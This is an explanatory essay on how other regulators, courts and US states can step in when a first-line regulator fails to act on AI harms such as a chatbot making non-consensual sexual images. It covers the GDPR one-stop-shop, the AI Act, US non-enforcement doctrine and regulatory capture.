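# Fallback enforcement when the first-line regulator does not act on AI harms

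## What fallback enforcement is and who polices AI first

Laws on artificial intelligence usually make one public authority, the *first-line regulator*, responsible for acting first against a given company or harm. That regulator may do nothing, act years late, or settle for a remedy that leaves the harm in place. *Fallback enforcement* is action that another body takes because the first-line regulator has not acted or has not acted adequately. The other body can be a central authority, a regulator in another country, an American state or a court.

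The need for fallback enforcement is greatest where a few regulators supervise many companies. In the European Union, a technology company's home country often supervises it. Many large companies have their headquarters in Ireland, Luxembourg and the Netherlands, where authorities may lack the staff and information to investigate them all, according to Mattioli (2025) in *Navigating the Complexities of the DSA's Enforcement Framework*. Adding regulators would not obviously help. *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026), which argues for a new enforcement agency, counts 315 bodies at EU level with some role in the Union's 171 digital laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, holds a third of the mandates in that count, but only 18 of its mandates are for enforcement, and they cover 12 of the laws.

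A fallback power needs a *trigger*, which is an event, deadline, vote or finding that permits or obliges the second body to step in. *Escalation* is the series of steps the case then follows. A regulator that steps in without a trigger is interfering in another body's case, and the company's lawyers will quickly argue this in court.

### Appeals, parallel enforcers and new rules

An appeal challenges a decision the regulator has made, while fallback enforcement responds to its failure to act. If the Commission's AI Office fines a company for breaking the EU's AI Act, for example, the company can appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A person who complained to a regulator and heard nothing can sometimes sue it for its silence. That suit looks like an appeal, but it is a form of fallback enforcement because its purpose is to get action where there was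 none.

*Concurrent enforcement* allows several authorities to enforce the same rule without waiting for one another or showing that another has failed to act. It can serve the same purpose as a fallback power, since one authority can still act when another does not. The two arrangements differ in what the second authority has to prove and how long it has to wait. For a person shown in a fake sexual image, most of the harm may occur during that wait.

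Legislators can also respond to a harm by changing the law. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the AI Act to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. A new rule of this kind is not fallback enforcement, because regulators still have to enforce it and may fail to do so.

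### Up, sideways and down

A case can move up to a central body. The clearest form is a *takeover*, in which the central body assumes the case and the first-line regulator loses its power over it. The European Commission can take over cases about the largest online platforms from national authorities. This helps only if the central body is more willing to act than the national one, and the Commission may not be. It also negotiates trade deals, and Zenner and Koomen report that in 2025, after American tariff threats, it delayed decisions against Apple and Meta under the EU's law on digital markets.

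Enforcement moves sideways when it passes to a peer, a regulator of the same rank in another country. That regulator can act on its own territory or join with others to overrule the regulator in charge. Peers have a motive to act because the people harmed may live in their country rather than the company's.

Downward fallback relies on a more mixed group of American states, people who complain, and courts. None of them needs a regulator's permission, but they do need a legal right to sue and the money or persistence to use it.

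### Who acts first in Europe

A hypothetical company runs a chatbot from California. It trained the underlying model itself and offers the chatbot through its own app. Its only EU office, in Dublin, makes the company's decisions about Europeans' personal data. In December 2026, users discover that the chatbot will turn an ordinary photograph of a real person into a realistic sexual image. The people in these images include a teacher in Lyon and a nurse in Ohio.

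Three EU laws, all of them regulations, could apply to the teacher's case. An EU regulation binds people and companies in every member state directly, without each national parliament having to pass its own version. But member states often still have to pass laws that name the enforcing authorities and give them powers.

That second step can go wrong, leaving a company bound by an obligation that no regulator yet has the job of enforcing. The AI Act's original list of banned practices became enforceable with penalties on 2 August 2025. A month earlier, Shrishak (2025), in *Ireland Should Urgently Designate Regulators To Enforce EU AI Act Prohibitions*, told the Irish government that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, could not file a complaint it was considering about TikTok's recommender system unless the state named an authority to receive it. Three weeks later, the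 minister signed the Irish Statute Book's *European Union (Artificial Intelligence) (Designation) Regulations 2025* (2025). The regulations named authorities for finance, law enforcement and several classes of regulated product, but did not explicitly assign the banned practices to any of them.

**Data protection.** The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, applies to the chatbot because a picture of an identifiable woman is personal data. National data protection authorities enforce it. Under its *one-stop-shop* system, cross-border cases go through the *lead authority*, which is the authority of the country where the company has its main EU establishment. Here that is Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which is also, as Zenner and Koomen note, the lead for most US platforms. The teacher can complain to the French authority in French, but that authority would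 normally have to let the Irish one lead the case.

If the Irish authority does nothing, the main fallback is action by another country's authority. The French authority can order temporary measures in France when the matter is urgent. It can also bring the case to the European Data Protection Board, where the national authorities sit together and can make decisions that bind one another. The teacher herself can sue the company, or take an authority that does not respond to court.

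**Online platforms.** The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs intermediary services, which carry or store information for their users. Each EU member state appoints a Digital Services Coordinator, and the Coordinator in the company's home country acts first. In Ireland, that is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. Enforcement differs for very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to Mattioli, the Commission alone enforces the extra duties that apply only to these services, and it has the primary role in enforcing their other duties, alongside the national authorities.

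It is unclear whether any of this covers the Dublin chatbot, because generating an image is different from storing one that a user has uploaded. The company would find it much harder to argue that it isn't covered if its app had a public feed where users post what they have made, because such a feed is an ordinary online platform. If the feed had a few million European users, Coimisiún na Meán would have to act first. If the regulator failed to act, the French Coordinator could ask it to assess the matter, and three Coordinators together could get the European Board for Digital Services, their joint advisory body, to make the request. The Board has no binding powers, but it can refer a case to the Commission. If the feed had 50 million users, the Commission would be largely responsible for it from the start.

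**The AI Act** contains the ban that fits the facts most closely. Since 2 December 2026 nobody may put on the EU market an AI system whose purpose is to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A general chatbot has other purposes, but the ban also covers any system for which such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has not built in reasonable safeguards. That probably includes a chatbot that undresses people in images on request, week after week.

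Most AI systems fall first to national *market surveillance authorities*, which check whether products on sale comply with the law. Ireland has divided this work among its existing sector regulators, an approach that Lynch and Davis (2026), in *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, call a distributed model. It had designated 15 authorities by September 2025, including the media regulator, according to Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Ireland*. Ireland has also created its own AI Office, separate from the Commission's. Under the Bill that the government published in June 2026, the Irish office coordinates the other authorities but does not police companies itself, according to the law firm William Fry's *Irish AI Office Loses Market Surveillance Role* (2026).

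The Dublin chatbot's first-line regulator would be the Commission's AI Office in Brussels, not any of these Irish bodies, because the company trained its own model. With some exceptions, the AI Office has exclusive competence over AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and over AI built into very large platforms. If the company had produced the same images with a model licensed from an unrelated developer, the case would have started with a national authority.

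When the EU's AI Office is the first-line regulator, no higher regulator can take over the case. A national market surveillance authority with good grounds for suspicion may ask the Office to act, and the Office then has four months to announce that it will use its powers or refuse with reasons. The teacher can also complain to the Office herself. She keeps any protection French law gives her image, privacy and dignity, because the European Parliament and Council left national remedies for individuals unchanged.

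### Who acts first in the United States

The nurse in Ohio faces a different arrangement, in which no single federal authority polices AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that treat consumers unfairly or deceive them, and the Justice Department prosecutes federal crimes and represents the federal government in court. Both enforce parts of the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Justice Department is therefore the first-line enforcer against a user who posts the nurse's picture, and the FTC is the first-line enforcer against a platform that ignores her request. Neither provision fits the chatbot company well, because the crime lies in publishing and the removal duty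 is aimed mainly at services that host what users post. The FTC's general power over unfair practices is probably the better federal tool against the company.

A *state attorney general*, the chief legal officer of a US state, can also investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. Attorneys general in states such as Ohio and California can use their own state's consumer protection law without waiting for federal authorities to act. This is concurrent enforcement by default. If the FTC and the Justice Department both take no action over the chatbot, the states can still act under powers they already had, and the nurse can sue for herself where state law gives her a claim.

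Congress can take away much of a state's authority to act on its own through *preemption*, the displacement of state law by federal law, which the US Constitution ranks higher. A federal *floor* lets states keep stricter rules, while a federal *ceiling* forbids them. If Congress set a ceiling on rules for chatbots, Ohio's attorney general could lose the state rules needed to bring a case, and would then need a role in enforcing the federal rules. The state would become a fallback enforcer, able to act only under the conditions Congress set.

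### Capture, forum shopping and credible triggers

One question raised by the Dublin chatbot is whether fallback powers counter *regulatory capture*, a regulator's systematic tilt towards the industry it oversees, and *forum shopping*, the choice of a location or legal structure to get a more lenient regulator or court. Opportunities for forum shopping differ between laws. Under the GDPR, the company chose its lead authority when it decided where in the EU to make its decisions about personal data. Under the AI Act, the address of its EU office does not affect which regulator comes first. Moving the chatbot into a subsidiary would not change the regulator either, because the AI Office's competence covers companies in the same group. Using another company's model would, but for a *frontier developer*, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, that would mean giving up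 its main product.

The other question is which triggers make escalation credible. A company will take the threat of a second enforcer seriously only if it expects that enforcer to act while the conduct is still profitable. A deadline for a regulator to answer a letter is easy to write into law and easy to meet. Triggers that transfer the case to another enforcer are harder to get agreement on, because each one takes power from an existing authority.

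## What counts as a failure to act

Suppose the teacher in Lyon complains in December 2026, the French authority passes her file to Dublin, and by the following summer she has heard nothing of substance. She cannot tell why. The Irish authority may have ranked other cases above hers, it may have no staff who can test an image model, or it may be slow. Its staff may have come to favour the company. The company may have set up in Ireland because it expected lenient treatment there.

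Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and the wrong remedy can do harm. More money helps an understaffed regulator but not a captured one. A strict deadline makes a slow regulator act sooner, but an understaffed one may meet it by closing files without reading them properly. If the Irish authority has lawfully prioritised other work, there is no failure for another body to correct.

### When a European authority may decline to act

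The law on that last point comes largely from two disputes with the same data protection authority, in the German state of Hesse.

One case concerned SCHUFA, a private credit agency. Two people who had obtained an early discharge from their debts wanted SCHUFA to delete its record of the discharge. The public insolvency register dropped such entries after six months, while SCHUFA kept them for three years. They complained to the Hessian data protection authority, which found the practice lawful, and they sued the authority. It argued that a complaint is a sort of petition, so a court could check only whether the authority had looked into the matter and sent an answer. According to the European Law Blog (2024), other data protection authorities held the same view.

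In *SCHUFA Holding (Discharge from remaining debts)* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a national court must be able to examine every question of fact and law in a data protection authority's decision. The national court may not replace the authority's choice of remedy with its own, and can check only that the choice was within the limits of the authority's discretion.

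The other dispute, Land Hessen, was about where those limits lie. An employee of a savings bank had looked up a customer's data several times without permission. The bank disciplined her, and she confirmed in writing that she had not copied or shared the data. The bank told the authority but not the customer, who found out by chance and complained. The authority took no measures against the bank, so the customer asked a court to make the authority act, arguing that it should have imposed a fine.

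In the Council of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (2024), the judges held that the complainant had no right to have the company fined. An authority that finds a breach must "react appropriately", and must use its corrective powers where doing so is appropriate, necessary and proportionate to remedy the breach. In exceptional cases, it may leave them unused if the company has already fixed the problem, its future compliance is assured, and inaction would not undermine strong enforcement of the rules.

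The teacher therefore has a strong case that the company broke the law, but a weaker one about how the Irish authority should respond. A chatbot that still generates undressed images of people clearly fails the Land Hessen conditions. If the company had switched the feature off within days and rebuilt it, the authority could perhaps close the case without a penalty. But Land Hessen involved one employee and one customer, and the exception would be harder to justify for a product with millions of users.

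A regulator that claims to have chosen its priorities should be able to show that it wrote its criteria before the case arrived, that it applies them to large companies as well as small ones, and what work it did instead. Data protection authorities may struggle to do this. Helen Dixon, Ireland's former data protection commissioner, complained that the GDPR sets no enforcement priorities, so an authority ends up working through complaints in order of arrival. Her examples, which appear in the Law Society of Ireland's *GDPR not useful for systemic issues* (2026), include golf club members who wanted CCTV footage to settle arguments over scores. When a case waits only because other complaints arrived first, the authority has not made a choice that a court could respect or a parliament could criticise. To fix this, the authority should set priorities and publish them.

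### When an American agency may decline to act

American agencies have much more freedom not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs in lethal injections because it had never approved them for that purpose, and the agency refused. The Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce, because the agency has to weigh its budget, its other work and its chances of winning, and judges are poorly placed to do so. The Court added that an agency is usually not coercing anyone when it declines to act.

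A challenger can overcome the presumption by showing that Congress set guidelines for using the enforcement power. The Court did not decide what should happen if an agency wrongly believes it has no jurisdiction, or adopts a general policy so extreme that it has abdicated its duties. An announced policy of never enforcing the 48-hour removal duty in the Take It Down Act might count as abdication, but an agency's silence about the nurse in Ohio would not.

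Delay has its own test, from the federal appeals court in Washington. In *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually shortened to TRAC, the judges listed six factors for deciding whether an agency has taken unreasonably long:

1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable from Congress may supply the content of that rule.
3. Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
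4. The court should consider what speeding up one matter would do to the agency's more important work.
5. It should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. It need not find any impropriety behind the delay.

The third and fifth factors favour the nurse, but she is unlikely to get to argue them. Courts can compel only a specific action that the law requires of an agency, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), and the FTC has no duty to rule on a consumer's complaint. TRAC mainly helps people waiting for a decision that the agency owes them. The teacher can ask a judge whether the Irish authority reached the right conclusion, but the nurse has no equivalent remedy against the FTC.

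### Too few staff, too little skill, too much time

A comparison with similar regulators is better evidence of a shortage than budgets or vacancy lists. Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste (2025), in *El papel de la Data Protection Commission de Irlanda*, give figures for the larger European data protection authorities. The Irish authority's budget rose from €7.5 million in 2017 to about €28 million in 2024, when it received 11,091 complaints. Spain's authority had €18.7 million and 18,855 complaints. That is roughly €2,500 per complaint in Ireland and €1,000 in Spain, and Spain's authority has imposed far more fines.

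These numbers are some evidence against the view that Ireland's authority only needs more money. But they make Spain look better than it should, because the Irish authority leads cases against the largest technology companies, which are more technical and more often contested. A better test would compare how long the two authorities take over cases of similar difficulty, but few comparable cases exist.

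A regulator can also have money but no one who can inspect a model. Borrowing engineers from another authority would help, as would moving the case to a body that employs some. If the regulator simply lacks funds, the national government is responsible, since the GDPR obliges each member state to give its authority the people, money and technical means it needs. It also helps to know whether the regulator asked for more and the government refused. If a government underfunds a regulator to please an industry, the resulting staff shortage is a symptom of the industry's influence on the government.

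Some delay comes mainly from unclear procedures rather than a lack of resources or willingness. The GDPR lacks detailed procedures for cross-border cases, and Dixon told the same conference that this had led to disputes "at every single step" of the early ones, many of which remain unresolved. A dated log of the case would show whether the delay came from the company's objections or from the regulator leaving the file unopened. If the objections took the time, the right remedy is clearer procedures and time limits. An unopened file suggests a lack of resources or willingness.

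A complainant can already sue the authority under the GDPR if it does not handle her complaint, or does not tell her about its progress or outcome within three months. The authority can probably defeat the second claim by writing to her regularly to say that the inquiry continues. She would then have to show that it was not really handling her complaint, and the evidence for that is in the authority's own files.

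### Capture and how to prove it

A captured regulator may be inactive or very active. The economist George Stigler, who gave the idea of capture its modern form in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), had active regulators in mind. He wrote that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Those benefits included rules that keep new competitors out and hold prices up. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) raises a related concern about AI: lawmakers in a hurry to protect the public may invite capture, because the experts they consult work for the dominant companies. Neither account helps much when a regulator has done nothing about a chatbot.

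Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a broader definition that covers weak enforcement as well as self-serving rules. Regulation is captured when it repeatedly leans away from the public interest and towards the industry's "by the intent and action of the industry itself" (quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*). A convincing diagnosis therefore has to state what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. It also has to show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately helped cause the shift.

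Most accusations of regulatory capture fall well short of proving it. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new railroad commission, since it would come to see things the railroads' way. The letter proves only that Olney expected the commission to be captured, though writers have cited it ever since as proof that it was.

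The public interest is unusually easy to state in the case of the Dublin chatbot. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that statutes can serve as the benchmark, and the AI Act now bans systems of this kind. Bias and company influence are harder to show. One stalled case does not establish a pattern of bias, and evidence of the company's role, such as private meetings, job offers and drafts exchanged with the regulator, would mostly be confidential.

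The article *Regulatory Capture* proposes a test that is easier to meet, based on the regulator's attitude. A captured official is persuaded by who is speaking rather than by the merits of the argument. The evidence is a body of decisions and non-decisions about resources, procedures and priorities. This test suits inaction better because it does not require direct evidence of the company's involvement. But it may also label an honest regulator who agrees with the industry as captured, and telling the two apart requires a view of what the regulator should have done. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* blames this normative element for scholars' failure to find an objective test.

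*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known study of regulatory capture in AI policy. The researchers interviewed 17 policy experts, mostly in the United States, in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways companies influence policy and asked which mattered most.

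| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing what information officials see | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These are counts of opinions about influence. Most interviewees did not think that American AI policy was captured, although many disliked how much influence the industry had. They said relatively little about enforcement, probably because there were no general-purpose AI rules to enforce at the time. One grantmaker recalled that officials had let Facebook carry racially targeted housing advertisements for years, mainly because they lacked the skill to understand what was happening and the staff to respond.

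In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 patterns of regulatory capture and searched for them in 100 news articles about the AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. They found 249 instances, most commonly narratives such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation. This is good evidence that companies try to shape policy, but news reports of these attempts cannot show that they changed policy, which is what Carpenter and Moss would want to know.

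The other paper, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of capture in public comments to American agencies. Some scholars suspect companies of using these comments to swamp agencies with technical material. The paper analysed 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. For comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. The paper found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture an agency through information. Companies can still lobby officials in private, and trade associations, which often speak for them, cited plenty of law.

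None of this research documents a regulator deciding to leave a company alone, so nobody yet knows how much inaction on AI comes from capture. The usual remedies for capture are to publish officials' meetings, restrict their moves into industry jobs and build expertise independent of the companies. Another option is a second enforcer, if the same companies have less influence over it.

### Choosing a regulator by choosing an address

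To prove forum shopping, a critic needs to show that the authority is more lenient than the alternatives and that the company chose it for that reason. Unlike capture, forum shopping does not require the company to influence anyone.

Under the GDPR, a company's lead authority depends on its *main establishment*, which is normally its central administration in the EU. If another of its EU offices decides why and how the company processes personal data, and has the power to put those decisions into effect, that office is the main establishment instead. In a 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board added that a company that makes these decisions outside the EU has no main establishment. It then has no lead authority, and any national authority can act against it.

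An office in Dublin is therefore not enough to make other regulators go through Ireland. Google had chosen Dublin for its European headquarters in 2003, but in January 2019 the French authority fined it €50 million without going through Ireland, having found that the Irish office was not making the relevant decisions about users' data when the complaints came in. The day after the fine, under a change it had announced in December, Google made its Irish company the *controller* for European users, meaning the company that answers for the data, without moving its headquarters. Outsiders can rarely see who makes such decisions inside a company, and Dixon said that companies' legal status, including their main establishment, had been in dispute "in almost every big case".

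The other large American developers are in Ireland too. Facebook, now Meta, chose Dublin in 2008. OpenAI announced an office there in September 2023 and made its Irish company the data controller for European users in February 2024. Anthropic launched its Claude chatbot in the EU in May 2024, and its controller for European users is also an Irish company. xAI's link to Ireland is through X, formerly Twitter, which came to Dublin in 2011. When X used Europeans' posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok in 2024, X's Irish company was the controller.

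Tax and staff may explain why technology companies chose Ireland better than lenient regulation does. Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste point to Ireland's 12.5 percent corporate tax rate and to the English language, which only Malta also offers within the EU. Drug and chip manufacturers have gone to Ireland too, and its data protection authority is unlikely to have been the reason. Google and Facebook arrived long before the one-stop-shop began in 2018. Regulation could still have played some part in their choice, since the Irish commissioner at the time could not impose serious penalties and had to rely on amicable settlements.

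The tax explanation is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both were losing money, so a low tax on profits was worth little to them at first, and Ireland introduced a 15 percent minimum for large groups in 2024. They had reason to want the thousands of experienced staff whom Google and Meta had gathered in Dublin. OpenAI also had a regulatory motive. In March 2023, when OpenAI had no EU establishment, the Italian authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and any other national authority could have done the same. A main establishment would give it one lead authority for cross-border cases.

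OpenAI could have had a single lead authority in Paris or Berlin, and wanting a single regulator does not mean it wanted a weak one. By September 2023 the Irish authority had fined Meta €1.2 billion, although other authorities had forced it to impose that fine. Most likely, companies opened offices in Dublin because of tax, language and staff, then gave their Irish subsidiaries formal control of the data because of the one-stop-shop. No public evidence shows that an AI developer picked Ireland because it expected leniency. Internal emails could show this, as could a company moving its data decisions to another country after the Irish authority became stricter.

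If such evidence appeared, a bigger Irish budget would be a poor answer, because companies could move to the next lenient country. The rules on which regulator leads would have to change. At the same event as Dixon, Herke Kranenborg, a European Commission lawyer speaking for himself, agreed with a proposal to send the bigger cross-border cases straight to a European body.

### Two years of quiet negotiation

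Cases are hardest to classify when the regulator took some action. Suppose the Irish authority opens an inquiry into the chatbot in January 2027 and says nothing in public for two years. In January 2029 it closes the inquiry without a fine, in return for the company's commitments to block requests to undress real people and to report on its progress twice a year.

The authority could argue that a negotiated fix may arrive sooner than a fine that the company fights in court. After Land Hessen, nobody can insist on a fine anyway. Critics cited by Leyva Ferzuli and Celeste would answer that the Irish authority's preference for amicable settlements weakens the GDPR's deterrent effect. Settlements also make review harder, because under Irish law a complaint resolved amicably counts as withdrawn. If the teacher had agreed to a settlement, there would be no decision for a court to examine.

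Whether the authority failed depends mostly on whether the chatbot kept producing the images in the meantime. If the company turned the feature off in the first week, the case resembles the savings bank's, because the harm had stopped and the authority spent the two years making sure it would not return. That counts as enforcement, although it was slow and the teacher should have heard more. If the chatbot went on producing the images until the end of 2028, the authority failed from the point when it knew enough to order a stop, because it could have temporarily limited or banned the processing while it negotiated.

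The terms matter too. If the company had offered the same commitments in March 2027, the authority gained nothing from the remaining 22 months, and somebody should ask whether it was short of staff or too close to the company. Commitments that the authority cannot enforce or cannot test would be a failure even if it had obtained them in a month.

In each of these versions, the public record shows the same thing, that the authority opened an inquiry, accepted commitments and closed the file. Another regulator could not tell from the record alone whether it had grounds to step in. But it could learn the most important fact without the authority's help, by opening an account and checking whether the chatbot still produces the images.

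## How other data protection authorities can overrule the lead authority

A French official who sees a chatbot digitally undress a stranger in a photograph cannot order the company to stop across Europe. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop, that decision belongs to the Irish authority. The French authority's main power is to change what the Irish authority decides. To do this, it needs a written draft decision to object to and the support of its counterparts in other countries.

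### From the complaint to the vote

Article 56 of the GDPR gives a company's cross-border cases to a lead authority, which is the one in the country of the company's main establishment. If authorities disagree about where that is, the European Data Protection Board decides. An authority can ask to keep a complaint if the matter substantially affects people only in its own country, and the lead authority then has three weeks to decide whether to take the case anyway. The teacher's complaint would not qualify, because the chatbot digitally undresses people in every member state.

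The French authority remains an *authority concerned*, as does any other authority that has received a complaint or whose residents are substantially affected by the processing. Article 60 of the GDPR obliges the lead authority to share information and seek agreement with these authorities. The lead authority investigates, hears the company and sends the other authorities a draft decision. They have four weeks to submit a "relevant and reasoned objection".

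Such an objection must dispute whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the proposed action against it complies with the GDPR. It must also show clearly that the draft decision poses significant risks to people's rights. If nobody objects in time, the draft binds all the authorities concerned.

A lead authority that accepts an objection circulates a revised draft, and the other authorities have two weeks to respond. This can settle a dispute without a vote. The *Annual Report 2025* of Ireland's Data Protection Commission describes a complaint against Microsoft, which had deleted a suspended user's files after the user asked for a copy. One authority objected to the Commission's draft, the two worked out a revised draft, and all the others accepted it.

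If the lead authority rejects an objection, it must refer the dispute to the Board under Article 65. The Board has one month to decide by a two-thirds majority, and can extend this by a month if the matter is complex. If it has still not decided, it has two more weeks to decide by a simple majority, with the chair's vote breaking a tie. The lead authority must then adopt, within a month, a final decision that follows the Board's. These deadlines limit how long the lead authority can delay the result once the dispute reaches the Board.

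### How the Board changed the WhatsApp decision

In December 2018 the Irish authority began investigating whether WhatsApp, owned by the company now called Meta, told people enough about what it did with their data. Two years later it sent the other authorities a draft proposing a fine of between €30 million and €50 million. Eight of them objected. The Irish authority referred the dispute to the Board in June 2021, and the Board decided it on 28 July.

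Part of the dispute concerned non-users whose phone numbers were in WhatsApp users' address books. WhatsApp converted these numbers into shortened codes, and the Irish authority had accepted in its draft decision that the codes were no longer personal data. The Board held that they were still personal data, which made WhatsApp's failure to inform non-users a more serious breach. It also found that WhatsApp had not properly explained the interests it relied on to use people's data, and that its failures together broke the GDPR's general principle of transparency.

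The Board left the Irish authority to set the new fine, but told it to consider the turnover of the whole Facebook group and to count every infringement toward the total instead of only the most serious one. The Board also cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three. The Irish authority then fined WhatsApp €225 million, four and a half times the top of its original range.

The Irish authority still wrote and signed the final decision, and it has to defend in the Irish courts a fine higher than it had wanted. Between 2020 and 2023 the Board settled nine disputes of this kind, eight of them about Irish drafts. The largest change came in 2023. The Irish authority had proposed no fine for Meta's transfers of data to the United States, but the Board required one, and Meta was fined €1.2 billion.

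### No draft, no vote

Other authorities can object only to a draft decision. The GDPR requires the lead authority to submit one "without delay" but sets no fixed deadline. If the lead authority never circulates a draft, the others therefore cannot outvote it, however many of them think the company is breaking the law. They can ask it for assistance, propose a joint investigation or, in urgent cases, take temporary measures on their own territory, but none of these options produces a decision that covers the whole EU.

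Two open Irish cases show how long this stage can last. In 2018 someone asked Meta for a copy of the information it held about them in internal databases, and Meta refused. The Irish authority produced a preliminary draft in October 2025, and Meta challenged it in court that December. In the other case, the authority opened an inquiry in April 2025 into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train the AI model Grok, and it was still gathering information at the end of the year.

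In September 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published the best-known criticism of the Irish authority's record, saying that it had left 98 percent of 164 major cross-border cases unresolved. The group was counting draft decisions, and by its count the authority had sent very few. The authority disputed this and in early 2022 published its own figures, which counted complaints. According to these, by the end of 2021 it had concluded about 65 percent of the 969 cross-border complaints it had handled as lead.

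Both figures could be right, because an authority can conclude a complaint by persuading the company to answer it, without deciding whether the company broke the law. The Irish measure is probably more useful to someone who wants her own data deleted. Counting drafts is a better way to measure whether other authorities had a chance to intervene.

According to the 2025 report, the Data Protection Commission has been the lead authority for 1,927 cross-border complaints since May 2018 and has concluded 1,519 of them, or 79 percent. In 2025 it received 315 and concluded 208, so its backlog grew. Of the complaints concluded that year, 163 ended in an amicable resolution, 34 were rejected or dismissed, and only six led to a decision after an inquiry. Four of those decisions were reprimands, two found no infringement, and none imposed a fine.

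The authority's large fines come from its large-scale inquiries, which it may open on its own initiative or after a complaint. It had 53 cross-border inquiries open at the end of 2025, and that year it fined TikTok €530 million for transferring Europeans' data to China. It has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since 2018, but a court must confirm each fine before the authority can collect it. In 2025 it collected €125,000, from a Dublin education body.

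TikTok's case shows that agreement among regulators does not guarantee a quick result. The other authorities accepted the Irish decision without a vote of the Board. TikTok appealed, and in November 2025 the Irish High Court suspended the order to stop the transfers until the appeal is decided. The Irish regulator has since obtained permission to appeal that ruling to the Supreme Court.

The EU's one-stop-shop has become busier. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Annual Report 2025 Executive Summary* (2026), authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and started 1,299 one-stop-shop procedures, of which 572 led to final decisions. *EDPB 2025 Annual Report*, by the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald, gives the 2024 figures as 350 cases and 982 procedures. These totals are a poor guide to large technology cases, because routine complaints go through the same procedure.

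The Board adopted no binding decisions in either year, which it interprets as a sign that authorities are increasingly able to agree. The Irish cases offer some support for this, because the Irish authority seems to have changed its approach after the Board overruled it. In December 2022 the Board rejected the Irish authority's view that Facebook and Instagram could justify targeted advertising on the basis of their contracts with users. In October 2024 the Irish authority decided that LinkedIn could not use that justification either, and fined it €310 million.

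But there would also be no votes if the hardest cases had not reached the draft stage. The Board counts only disputes over existing drafts, so finding out how many drafts are missing would require knowing how long each open inquiry has been running.

### Ordering a wider investigation

A lead authority can also leave the most difficult question out of its draft. This happened in the Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp cases that the Board decided in December 2022. People in Austria, Belgium and Germany had complained in 2018 about how the three services used their data, including for targeted advertising. In its drafts, the Irish authority did not properly examine whether the services were using sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The Board told the Irish authority to investigate this and write new drafts.

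The Irish authority responded by suing the Board. It argued that the Board could correct a draft decision but could not order an investigation into matters the draft left out. The General Court, whose rulings can be appealed to the Court of Justice, rejected this argument in *Data Protection Commission v European Data Protection Board* (2025). The judges reasoned that a gap in the analysis can make it impossible to know whether a company broke the law, so another authority may object to the gap itself.

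The Irish authority had also argued that reopening investigations would defeat the purpose of a one-stop-shop, which is to spare companies and complainants repeated proceedings. The judges answered that simpler procedure matters less than the fundamental right to data protection. They added that a lead authority could avoid reopening an investigation by covering everything relevant from the start.

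Under the judgment, a lead authority can no longer keep a question from its peers by leaving it out of its investigation. But the lead authority still controls the timing. The General Court said that an authority told to widen its investigation need not put that work ahead of its other tasks, and that only national courts can review how it sets its priorities. In an ordinary dispute, the Board can make the Irish authority investigate more, but cannot set a deadline. The exception is an urgent binding decision, which can oblige the authority to deal with a case straight away.

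The Irish authority's annual report lists the case as concluded and mentions no appeal.

### Companies can now sue the Board

WhatsApp also asked the General Court to annul the Board's 2021 decision. In December 2022 the court refused to hear the case. It considered the Board's decision only an intermediate step, and said WhatsApp should challenge the Irish authority's final decision in the Irish courts.

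The Court of Justice reversed this on 10 February 2026 (*Judgment of the Court in Case C-97/23 P*, 2026). The Board's decision had settled whether WhatsApp broke the rules in question, and the Irish authority had no discretion to reach a different result. The decision therefore affected WhatsApp directly, and WhatsApp could challenge it. More than four years after the fine, the Court sent the case back to the General Court to decide, among other things, whether WhatsApp had infringed the GDPR.

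A body that decides whether a company broke the law should have to defend its reasoning before a judge. But each decision that overrules a lead authority can now lead to two sets of proceedings, one against the Board in Luxembourg and one against the final decision in the lead authority's country.

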